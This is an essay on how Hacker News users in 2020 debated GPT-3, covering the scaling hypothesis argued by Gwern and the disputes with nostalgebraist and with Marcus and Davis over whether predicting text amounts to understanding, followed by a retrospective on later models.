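# Hacker News in 2020: GPT-3, the scaling hypothesis and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

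## Hacker News, GPT-3 and the threads of 2020

Hacker News is a website, owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator, where programmers share links and argue about them. In 2020 many of the arguments were about artificial intelligence, especially GPT-3, a program from the San Francisco company OpenAI that could continue almost any text, sometimes well enough to pass for a human writer. Some users thought such programs would become generally intelligent if their makers kept enlarging them. Others answered that predicting text is not the same as understanding it. Still others cared more about who controlled the programs and whom they might harm than about what they could do. Two events at the end of the year gave users more to argue about. DeepMind, Google's sister company, announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, left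 Google in circumstances that she and the company described differently.

### How Hacker News works

A user submits a link or a question, and other users comment beneath it. The submission and its comments together make a thread. Anyone with an account can upvote a submission, which adds a point, but nobody can downvote one. Users can downvote comments after earning 501 "karma", according to Wikipedia's *Hacker News*. Karma is roughly the upvotes on everything a user has posted minus the downvotes. Downvoted comments appear in faded type.

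The front page favours what is popular and new. In its list of frequently asked questions, Hacker News gives the basic rule, which is to divide a submission's points by a power of its age:

score = points / age^g

The exponent g goes by the name of "gravity" in *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), an outside analysis of the site. Suppose for illustration that g were 2. A thread with 100 points after two hours would score 25, and two hours later it would need 400 points to score 25 again. So a thread sinks unless votes keep arriving faster and faster. (In 2013 the software recomputed a thread's place mainly when somebody upvoted it, so one that had stopped collecting votes could sit too high for many minutes.)

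A post's rank depends on more than its points and age. The site's software also demotes what its team calls "overheated discussions" and looks for rigged votes, and moderators can move a submission by hand. Any user with 30 karma can flag a post as breaking the guidelines or not belonging on the site. Enough flags will kill the post, which hides it from everyone who has not turned on a setting to see dead posts, but other users can vouch for it and bring it back. Moderators, the best known of whom is Daniel Gackle ("dang"), review the flags and, according to Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News*, take the right to flag away from users who abuse it.

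Outsiders have to guess at much of how Hacker News is moderated. In *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, DeVault (2017) tried to learn how the moderators worked by sampling the front page every five minutes and the top 500 submissions every half hour, and recording each change of title, link or status. This method could not show the reasons for the changes.

Y Combinator's ownership of Hacker News matters here because Sam Altman ran the firm until 2019 and then went full time to lead OpenAI, the company whose product the users were arguing about. Y Combinator funds the site, but the site says that its team is editorially independent and that its moderators intervene less when Y Combinator or one of its start-ups is the topic. This is only a stated policy, but it should at least limit bias in the owner's favour.

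### What GPT-3 was

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are mostly words or parts of words. To write, the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In training, the computer runs the program on real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

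*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which OpenAI released on 28 May 2020, described GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the model on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of these came from Common Crawl, a public copy of a large part of the web, which OpenAI had filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. Most of the rest came from books and from web pages that people had linked to, with 3% from Wikipedia. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion and came out the year before.

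GPT-3's design was largely the same as its predecessor's. Brown and colleagues wrote that they had used the "same model and architecture" as GPT-2, except that in some layers each token draws only on nearby tokens instead of on everything that came before. People on Hacker News who thought OpenAI had merely spent more money could cite this similarity as proof, while those who thought size was what mattered could treat GPT-3 as a nearly clean test of their view.

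The novelty lay in how people could use it. Until then, the usual way to make a language model do a particular job, such as answering questions about a passage, was fine-tuning: collect thousands or hundreds of thousands of worked examples and train the model further on them, which changes its parameters. Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone. They put a few examples, typically between 10 and 100, into the prompt, the text that the model is to continue, and let it carry on. This is few-shot learning. One of their prompts asked for corrections of English grammar. Cut down to a single example, and with shorter labels, it looks like this:

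```
Poor: I eated the purple berries.
Good: I ate the purple berries.
Poor: The patient was died.
Good:
```

GPT-3 supplied "The patient died." Nobody had trained it to correct grammar, but a corrected sentence is the most likely continuation of such a list, so a program that predicts text well enough will produce one. It could also make mistakes that a careless reader would miss. Given a clumsy sentence about renting a house cheap, it fixed the grammar but dropped the word "cheap".

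GPT-3's performance varied by task. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, it answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with several, which beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, it scored 79.3%, compared with 85.6% for the best fine-tuned model and 95.6% for people. When Brown and colleagues asked about 80 Americans to tell its short news articles from real ones, the participants were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Neither GPT-3 nor any of the seven smaller models the team trained for comparison could recover a word from its reversed spelling.

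Some of these scores may be too high, because a bug in the filter meant to remove test questions from the training data let some through. Training the model again would have cost too much, so the team estimated the effect afterwards, found it small on most tests, and marked or withheld the results that looked inflated.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises a task from its training, and they chose terms that covered both possibilities. They did have some evidence for real learning. In one test they put random punctuation between the letters of a word and asked for the word back. GPT-3 solved 66.9% of these puzzles with examples in the prompt, but without examples it rarely solved these or any of the other word-scrambling tasks. Such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web, though the team admitted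 that they could not be certain. Examples also tended to help larger models more. A reader could take that as a curiosity about benchmarks or as a hint of what a still larger model would do.

### The threads

The paper reached Hacker News the next day, and users submitted several essays about it over the following two months. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that larger networks would keep getting more intelligent. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, asked readers to lower their expectations, and "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper?" described the program as little more than a bigger GPT-2. In June OpenAI opened an API that let invited programmers send prompts to models that stayed on the company's own computers.

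Most of the figures below come from *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide*, a reading list by Lambda, a company that sells computing for machine learning. The date and points for the API thread come from Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a tally of submissions that link to OpenAI's own pages. A dash marks a date or comment count that neither list gives.

| Date (2020) | Thread | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
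| 29 May | GPT-3: Language Models are Few-Shot Learners (the paper) | 431 | 291 |
| 11 June | OpenAI API | 516 | – |
| 18 July | Gwern Branwen on GPT-3 | 291 | 200 |
| 18 July | Max Woolf, "Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API" | 256 | 181 |
| 27 July | "How GPT-3 Works" | 175 | 58 |
| – | "GPT-3 Creative Fiction" | 234 | 97 |
| – | "Why GPT-3 Matters" | 198 | 142 |
| – | "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper?" | 142 | 80 |
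| – | "GPT-3 and Scaling Trends" | 62 | 18 |

The first row fits poorly with Gwern's later account. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he recalled that the paper had appeared to "no fanfare and much scoffing", and that "A Disappointing Paper" had been "the consensus". According to him, opinion had changed half a year later, and researchers were saying they had expected the result all along.

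The GPT-3 paper did attract attention on Hacker News, contrary to Gwern's "no fanfare". Its thread drew 431 points and 291 comments, more of both than any other GPT-3 thread in Lambda's list, and the paper got another 271 points on Reddit. But this was not exceptional for OpenAI. Jukebox, its music generator, had received 470 points four weeks earlier, and the API later received 516. Programmers seem to have treated the paper as a solid piece of news from a laboratory they already followed. If Gwern meant that few people saw the paper as a turning point, he could still be right.

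They are weaker evidence about the scoffing. One clue is the ratio of comments to points. The threads on the paper, on Gwern's essay, on Woolf's and on "Why GPT-3 Matters" all have about seven comments for every ten points, while the thread on "How GPT-3 Works", a visual explainer, has about three. People evidently had more to say about what GPT-3 meant than about how it ran. Some of that must have been disagreement, but the ratio doesn't show whether the scoffers were winning. "A Disappointing Paper?" got a third as many points as the paper itself and under half as many as Gwern's enthusiastic essay. Those are weak grounds for calling its verdict the general view, at least among programmers.

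Gwern may have had researchers in mind, and the reception of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, is better evidence of their views than any thread. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its meeting that December. In the reports that accompany the paper, one reviewer called it "seminal". Reviewers write months before the meeting, so at least one specialist was fully persuaded well within Gwern's half year. The conference then gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award. This fits Gwern's account of a quick change of mind, but it also fits a field that was divided from the start.

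### What a thread is evidence of

In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published an article listing absurd continuations by GPT-3, including one about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit. A commenter on Hacker News objected that they "don't understand prompt design well enough to evaluate the model properly", since the prompt had strongly suggested the bathing suit. The argument that a bad answer may be the fault of a bad prompt was therefore already in circulation that year, though the thread doesn't show how many readers accepted it.

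Points don't reveal much about whether readers agreed with an essay. The site's team asks users to vote for what they find intellectually interesting, and a person can upvote an essay because they want to see it criticized. Woolf's call for caution and Gwern's call for excitement appeared on the same day, and Gwern's finished 35 points ahead. That doesn't mean more readers agreed with Gwern, since the same people may have voted for both.

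The people in the threads were mostly programmers who chose to comment, and some had a stake in the matter, so they weren't a representative sample of any group. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, submitted the API thread under the username gdb. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, wrote that summer, in a post that Lambda reprints, "Hackers are fascinated by GPT-3. To everyone else it seems a toy." The table supports his claim that hackers were fascinated, though some of them also thought GPT-3 was a toy.

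Comparisons between topics are the most likely to mislead. In a 2014 Hacker News thread about the site's ranking, one participant complained that it penalised stories on social issues. A reply, written as if from the site's own team, denied that the formula considered social issues, apart from a few temporary special cases, and attributed the effect mostly to users' flags and to software that detects rigged votes. Even if that is right, a story that enough users flag drops out of sight sooner and collects fewer points. A paper on language models is unlikely to be flagged, but a thread about why a Black woman who studied the harms of AI had left Google was much more likely to be, so a low score for that thread could mean either that people did not care or that they cared enough to flag it.

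## The case that scale would bring general intelligence

OpenAI had changed little between GPT-2 and GPT-3 except the size, yet the larger program could do things that the smaller one could not. Gwern took this as support for what he called the scaling hypothesis, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a strong and a weak version of it. In the strong version, once researchers have found a design that can grow, they need only keep enlarging it. Sophisticated behaviour will then appear by itself, because it is the easiest way to do well on a large and varied body of training data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time, though each may improve with size. Gwern thought OpenAI was betting on the strong version and that GPT-3 had made that bet look promising.

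He first made the argument in his monthly newsletter. *May 2020 News* (2020) still has the heading "On GPT-3: Meta-Learning, Scaling, Implications, And Deep Theory", but the text under it has moved to the separate essay. The Hacker News thread of 18 July was probably about the newsletter version, since Lambda lists the piece simply as "GPT-3". The essay contains a passage dated 26 October 2020 and links to work from later years, so some of it was written after the July thread.

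### Why prediction might require understanding

Gwern's argument starts with how a language model improves during training. He measured its error in bits per character, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. A program that guesses at random among 256 possible characters has an error of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare lowers the error to about 5, and learning to spell and punctuate lowers it to 3 or 4. The model then learns which words often occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington". At around 2 bits its sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 bits it can write a few sentences at a time that pass for human writing.

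People do better than that, at about 0.7 bits by Gwern's estimate. (In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and got a range of 0.6 to 1.3.) Gwern thought that most of what we call intelligence was in this seemingly small gap between model and human. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", any reader notices the wrong pronoun, though it is off by only one letter. Always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, would improve a model's score by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago, or that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, would improve it even less. A model would have to get all such things right to remove its last errors, so Gwern concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

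This argument concerns a perfect predictor, and a real model might never come close to one. Gwern admitted that the reasoning had always felt "too much like a magic trick" to him. Training might need more text than exists. The model might use all its capacity to memorise facts, or its design might be incapable of abstraction at any size.

Gwern answered the worry about memorising by arguing that its advantage disappears as the data grows. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first storing them takes less space. But the web contains far more sums than that, so with enough data the general method becomes the more compact way to predict them all, and training should eventually favour it. Gwern suggested that learning from examples in the prompt arose in the same way, as a general method that replaced many special ones.

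None of this shows how large a model has to be. Gwern relied on measurements for that. Based on results from other large models, he had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its error was still falling at the predicted rate.

### The scaling law

The schedule came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published in January 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes and found that the error followed a simple formula, as long as neither data nor computing power ran short:

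loss = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. The loss measures the model's error on a test text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a reduction of about 16%. Making it a hundred times larger reduces the loss by about 30%. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, so the gains are dependable but expensive. Papernotes' *GPT-3*, a set of notes on the GPT-3 paper, treats the eight models that OpenAI trained for it as a confirmation of this law.

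Gwern used a similar formula, which relates loss to computing power, to predict the loss of a successor to GPT-3. The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of about 1.73. A successor trained with a thousand times the computing power would reach about 1.24, 28% lower.

He mixed up units when he compared this with the past. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it, but the 3.3 uses logarithms to base 2 and GPT-3's 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was only about a quarter. Even that is rough, because OpenAI measured the two models on different text. The correction helps his case, because GPT-3's new abilities had come with a smaller fall in loss than he thought, and the next thousandfold increase was predicted to bring another fall of about the same size. GPT-2's loss was equivalent to choosing the next token from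 ten equally likely options. For GPT-3 the number was between five and six, and for the imagined successor it would be between three and four.

### Falling error and new abilities

Gwern asked himself what the successor would be able to do and answered, "I don't know." He could not work it out from the formula, because it predicts an average over all text and any one skill contributes very little to that average.

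Arithmetic shows how wide the gap can be. Brown and colleagues gave each of their eight models sums to solve, with worked examples in the prompt. These are the results for the two largest:

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half right | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half right | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
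| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |

Under the scaling law, going from 13 to 175 billion parameters should lower the loss by about 18%. Over the same step, three-digit subtraction went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right, while five-digit subtraction stayed nearly always wrong. The formula could not have predicted either result. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which tries to project the scores of larger models from those of these eight, starts from the same difficulty, which is that the scaling laws don't apply directly to tests that differ from the task the models trained on.

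Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, which counts a sum as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, and the digits are independent, it will get a three-digit answer right one time in eight. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, it will get the whole answer right 73% of the time. Steady improvement on each digit can thus look like a leap in the score. This helps forecasters only a little, because they still have to know in advance which skill to watch.

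The sums also bear on Gwern's claim that methods replace memorising. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 cannot have copied most of its answers. It often failed to carry a one, which suggests that it was using a faulty method rather than misremembering answers. But GPT-3 had at best learned part of the method, because it did worse with five digits than with three, and a person who has learned to add would only be slower. Gwern partly blamed the way OpenAI cut text into tokens, which can split a number in odd places.

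### Cost, data and diminishing returns

An obvious objection in 2020 was the price. Li estimated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that training GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million even on the cheapest rented processors, more than most university laboratories could pay. Gwern replied that machine learning researchers were comparing the price with the wrong things. He thought models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, and that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would cost at most a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. Governments and large companies routinely spend such sums.

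In an essay called "Are we in an AI overhang?", the machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued that technology companies could already afford a much larger model than GPT-3. An overhang is a situation in which people could already build something far more powerful but haven't decided to. According to the passage posted on the news site Slashdot by 28 July (*Are We in an AI Overhang?*, 2020), Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and about as much again on buildings and equipment, or very roughly $100 billion altogether. Jones therefore considered spending $1 billion to make GPT-3 a hundred times larger "entirely plausible right now". He thought the companies lacked an executive who saw language models as a source of profit.

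Running such a model also looked affordable. Jones estimated that GPT-3 could produce about 500 pages for a dollar. A model that cost a thousand times as much to run would produce a page for $2, which is too expensive for casual experiments but cheap compared with a human writer.

Data was a harder problem. By Jones's reading of the scaling laws, the text a model needs grows with the square root of the computing power. A thousandfold increase in computing power would then require about 32 times as much text, taking GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to roughly 10 trillion. In 2020 it was unclear whether anyone could find that much text worth training on.

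Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that two of their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other, because the one based on computing power would predict a lower loss than the one based on data allowed. Their best guess was that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. GPT-3 had used 3,640, so the law for computing power might fail before anyone tripled that amount. Defenders of scaling replied that the estimate was rough, that the true figure could be a hundred times higher, and that GPT-3 had shown no sign of departing from the curve.

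People also objected that scaling had diminishing returns, a phrase they used in two senses. One was that each improvement takes more resources than the one before, which follows from the scaling law and which nobody disputed. In a later note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern argued that the phrase should instead mean results worse than the known power laws predict. That is a fair test of the laws, but it doesn't settle whether the results are worth the money, which depends on what a model with a lower loss can do.

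### Larger but no smarter

In November 2021, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had also written "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper?", accepted nearly all of this argument but rejected its conclusion. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) set out the enthusiasts' argument as a series of steps. nostalgebraist agreed that the loss would keep falling but doubted the fourth step, that a falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

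The replies about cost and data do not answer this objection, because nostalgebraist accepted that the larger models could exist. Nostalgebraist expected them to be useful, and expected people to make "wonderful new things" with them, but thought they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not. They would write more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but would remain weak at such reasoning compared with their other skills, and "little will come of it". At most, they might one day serve as components of an AGI.

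Gwern's numbers give this view some support. If remembering who has died in a story lowers a model's loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, the model can reduce its loss for a long time by improving at other things, such as rare names or the house style of a particular website. Gwern's argument depended on the valuable skills appearing at levels of loss that people could afford to reach, and no formula predicted that they would. The arithmetic results were his best evidence that some would, but they also looked least like the results on other tests, so they were a risky basis for a general rule.

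A commenter called janus, who claimed to be one of the enthusiasts, praised the post as the best on language models in a long time and agreed that the fourth step was a crux of the disagreement between the two sides. In 2021 neither side could do much to settle it except wait for larger models.

### The forecast in late 2026

Larger models later reasoned well enough to help settle open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to settle problems including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a writer called djbinder counted 32 of the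 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that later models would be no smarter than GPT-3, because a proof that merely sounds right will fail when a computer checks it. On the narrower question of whether language models could come to reason, Gwern was therefore closer to the truth than nostalgebraist. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check the answers and developers can reward a model for correct ones. Success there doesn't establish the full range of abilities that AGI implies.

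That kind of reward also complicates the verdict, because it comes from reinforcement learning rather than text prediction. Developers now add this stage after the first stage of training. The model tries a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Nostalgebraist's claim was about what a lower loss would bring by itself, but the models that proved theorems had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Gwern anticipated this more than his slogan suggests. In 2020 he wondered whether people would soon be discussing networks a hundred times the size of GPT-3, trained on images and video as well as text, at the core of a system that learned by trial and error on thousands of tasks, including coding. In October 2025 he added a note to the passage that read "Roughly, yes."

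Jared Kaplan, who worked on the scaling law, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods, rather than more computing power, had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

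GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days come to about 3 × 10^23 operations, so those Claude models used at most about 320 times as much computing power. If OpenAI's methods had stayed as they were in 2020, that increase would have cut the loss by only 24% by the formula Gwern used, about the same as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Arithmetic improved so abruptly that a fall of that size could perhaps turn a program that fails at five-digit addition into one that proves theorems. But Kaplan's account makes it much more likely that better methods produced a large part of the improvement. He also argued that a model's success at predicting text leaves out much of what makes it capable, which concedes something to nostalgebraist.

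Kaplan was arguing against a proposal from OpenAI's leaders to limit AI by that measure, so he had a reason to stress its faults. His figures for training are harder to discount, and he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments on computers. To that extent, the effects of better methods and more computing power are difficult to separate.

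The newsletter that carried Gwern's argument also linked to a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that training a network to the level of a famous 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computing power than it had in 2012. Gwern expected such savings and thought they would make scaling cheaper. He described GPT-3 as an obsolete design trained in the crudest way. His message was roughly that large networks would keep improving and that their makers would also learn to train them better.

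The strong hypothesis claimed that scale alone would be enough to produce general intelligence. Larger models did keep improving, and they acquired abilities that nobody had designed individually. Two years after GPT-3, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the hypothesis "holds up". But no laboratory has shown that scale alone was enough, because none kept its methods fixed while it enlarged its models. The developers who believed most firmly in scale also changed their methods, and by Kaplan's account those changes mattered more than scale.

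Gwern was most clearly wrong about how OpenAI's rivals would respond to GPT-3. As of 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, no other organisation had trained a comparable model, and he complained that the rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought it unlikely that many of them would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", but they did both. Jones, who had argued that the money was available and only the will was missing, was a better guide to what the companies would do.

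## The case that predicting text is not understanding

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis thought GPT-3 had become very good at predicting text with hardly any understanding of what the text was about. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which MIT Technology Review published in August 2020, they argued that the program had learned correlations between words "and nothing more". Gwern, by contrast, thought that a program could not become very good at predicting text without coming to understand what it was about.

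### The tests

OpenAI had put off the pair's requests for access to GPT-3, though it had given it to many journalists. A colleague who had access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them, which kept the number of tests small. The article prints six of these tests, all of them failures, and links to the rest, so the article alone doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed.

In one prompt, a lawyer's suit trousers are badly stained, but a bathing suit is clean, stylish and expensive. GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, where a bailiff shows the lawyer in. In another prompt, the narrator dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's yesterday, hasn't picked them up, and asks where they are. GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

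In a third prompt, someone with a bad cold adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis explained that a death often follows sentences like these, so GPT-3 had supplied one without inferring anything about grape juice. They compared the process to "a massive act of cutting and pasting".

That guess about the juice is plausible, but they could not inspect the training data or the model. As a general description of GPT-3, it fits the arithmetic results badly, because the program cannot have copied most of them.

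### Bad prompts or bad understanding

GPT-3's defenders in the Hacker News thread replied that it was built to continue documents, and that anyone who read about the lawyer's beautiful bathing suit in a book would expect the lawyer to put it on. They added that a person asked to continue a monologue that ended in a question might well write another line of it instead of an answer. One commenter pointed out that readers of the article knew it was a test of logic, while GPT-3 had only the prompt.

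Skeptics thought this defense conceded their point. "If it did have a real understanding, prompt construction wouldn't matter as much," one commenter wrote. Another complained that the same excuse would cover any output. A third imagined a company whose chatbot had told a customer "noone cares, go away", and who then explained that the reply was really performance art about capitalism.

The complaint is a good one, because if every absurd answer counts as a correct reading of an absurd prompt, nothing can count against GPT-3. Defenders responded by changing the prompt to see what happened. One of them asked about the dry cleaner's again, this time after a sample question and answer about the days of the week, and reported that GPT-3 replied, "They are in the dryer." Defenders noted that it had now answered the question, which it had evaded before, and had tried to keep track of the clothes.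 The answer was still wrong, as critics noted, because a dry cleaner's is not a dryer.

Someone else reran a prompt in which a party guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3's continuation in the article had digressed to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In the rerun, the cigarette burned a hole in the tablecloth, and the guest then went to a dreamlike party where even the dog was dressed up. GPT-3's output is partly random, so a single continuation, good or bad, is weak evidence.

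The experiment that most weakened the defence was run by a commenter who also had doubts about the prompts. In another of the article's stories, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half and remove the top. The commenter gave GPT-3 the article itself, up to the point where Marcus and Davis start to explain what is wrong with this, and let it finish the explanation. The prompt contained nothing to suggest that a joke was wanted. GPT-3 matched the tone of an expert listing errors, but the errors it listed included "the saw is not a living room" and that nobody can eat the top half of a door. It also invented a test about buying a casket for a friend's dead dog, and added a note criticising GPT-3 for thinking this normal.

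Marcus and Davis had expected people to defend GPT-3 by rewording the prompts. They had reworded the juice prompt themselves, introducing the story as a question about dangerous mixtures and offering two answers. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe", though a guess would have been right half the time. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Nobody in the thread answered this. A successful prompt shows that a model can produce the right answer, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether the prompt succeeded.

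This objection concerns GPT-3's reliability, but Marcus and Davis used it to support a larger claim, that GPT-3 had "only the dimmest sense" of what its words meant. People who understand a subject also answer differently when someone rephrases a question, though their answers seldom vary as much. A fairer test would use some of the questions to choose one wording, then use that wording unchanged on the others.

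Summers-Stay likened GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and knows the world only from books, a comparison both sides could have accepted. Such an actor would go to court in a bathing suit if the scene called for it. That would reveal little about what the actor knows, but it would still be a mistake to take the actor's medical advice.

### Form and meaning

One commenter traced the sceptics' position to a paper that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had published earlier in 2020. Bender and Koller distinguished the form of a language, its marks and sounds, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language. They argued that a program trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Bender also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google.

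"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates the argument with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people stranded there. The octopus can keep up small talk. But when a bear attacks one of the islanders and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

A sceptic in the thread made a similar point with a code. If a stands for p, c for r, d for k and e for j, anyone can turn "a a a c a d e e a c" into "p p p r p k j j p r", but nobody will know what either string means. Defining words by other words only helps someone who already understands some of them.

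Others replied that this argument would also rule out human understanding. When a person looks at a tree, the brain receives only electrical signals, which are also just form, and nobody tells it what they mean. If people can get meaning from those signals, it isn't obvious why a program could never get it from text.

This reply weakens the claim that meaning can't be learned from form. People wrote much of the text in response to real things, such as trees and bears, so it carries traces of how those things behave. But one of the commenters who made the reply also saw an important difference between people and GPT-3. A person acts and then sees what happens, so a child who misuses a word soon finds out. GPT-3's outputs during training had no effect on the text it was given next.

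The discussion then turned to a test in which Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle", an invented word, means to jump up and down really fast, and asked it to use the word in a sentence. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". One commenter took this as proof that GPT-3 knew something about meaning. A sceptic replied with a joke from the British comedy *The IT Crowd*, in which a man asked to use "Tnetennba" in a sentence says, "Good morning. That's a nice Tnetennba."

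The joke works because any noun would fit his sentence, whereas GPT-3's only fits something that an excited child might do several times. GPT-3 had also turned "do a farduddle" into a plural without help. But "cartwheels" would have fitted just as well, so the sentence shows that GPT-3 used part of the definition, and perhaps only part.

The commenter who had credited GPT-3 with understanding defined it, when pressed, as being able to apply something in a context one hasn't seen before. The sceptic found this too broad. When asked whether any test would be convincing, the sceptic said that none existed yet, because researchers had no accepted definition of understanding to base one on. But without a definition, there was also no basis for stating flatly that GPT-3 understood nothing, as several people in the thread did.

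### Two narrower complaints

Nostalgebraist had also noticed the farduddle example and thought it should have been the paper's main result. According to "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", which nostalgebraist wrote within days of the paper's release, language models had long had trouble with tasks of this kind, which linguists use to study children. Brown and colleagues reported six successes in six attempts and went no further, but measured in detail some 40 tasks that nostalgebraist found less interesting.

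Nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and did not doubt that such programs were impressive. The post's complaint was that GPT-3, as "just a bigger GPT-2", came too late to be news. GPT-2 had already shown that enlarging a language model brought surprising gains, and other groups had since built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist thought that by 2020 everybody knew larger models worked better.

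The gains from few-shot learning were also uneven. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, one example in the prompt helped, but further examples added little. The gains looked better in a graph for the puzzles with random punctuation.

The arithmetic tests puzzled nostalgebraist most, because the prompts contained 50 solved sums. If GPT-3 had learned to add during training, it should have needed only one or two examples to recognize the task, and the fiftieth should have added nothing. If it was instead working out the rules of addition from the examples, it was a general reasoner, an astonishing result that the team did not claim. This is a strong objection to using arithmetic as a demonstration of learning from a prompt, but GPT-3 could still do the sums.

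About a year and a half later, nostalgebraist reviewed the post and stood by most of it, but withdrew the remark that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind one could imagine. Nostalgebraist had also made a more consequential mistake by assuming that nobody would use prompts as a practical technique, when writing to a model in ordinary language is now the usual way to use one. Nostalgebraist had been completely surprised by the release of the API.

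Max Woolf objected that GPT-3 was too unreliable for practical use. He had it write humorous tweets and judged 30–40% of them usable, up from 5–10% with GPT-2. He called the improvement massive but said a 60–70% failure rate was "patently unsuitable for a production application", in a passage that Willison (2020) quoted on the day the essay reached Hacker News.

Whether that follows depends on whether someone screens the output before it is published. At the midpoints of Woolf's ranges, and assuming each tweet succeeds or fails independently, someone who asks for five tweets and keeps the best would get at least one usable tweet 88% of the time with GPT-3, against 32% with GPT-2. That makes GPT-3 a useful tool for a comedy writer, but Woolf was right about a company that posts whatever comes out. Jokes are also easier to screen than some other output, because a bad joke is easy to spot and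 a wrong answer about mixing drinks may not be.

### The same tests today

Current chatbots handle prompts like these easily. They can answer that the clothes are still at the dry cleaner's and that grape juice is harmless. Much of the dispute over how to word prompts no longer applies either, because developers now train their models to answer questions, and users no longer have to write a question as an unfinished document.

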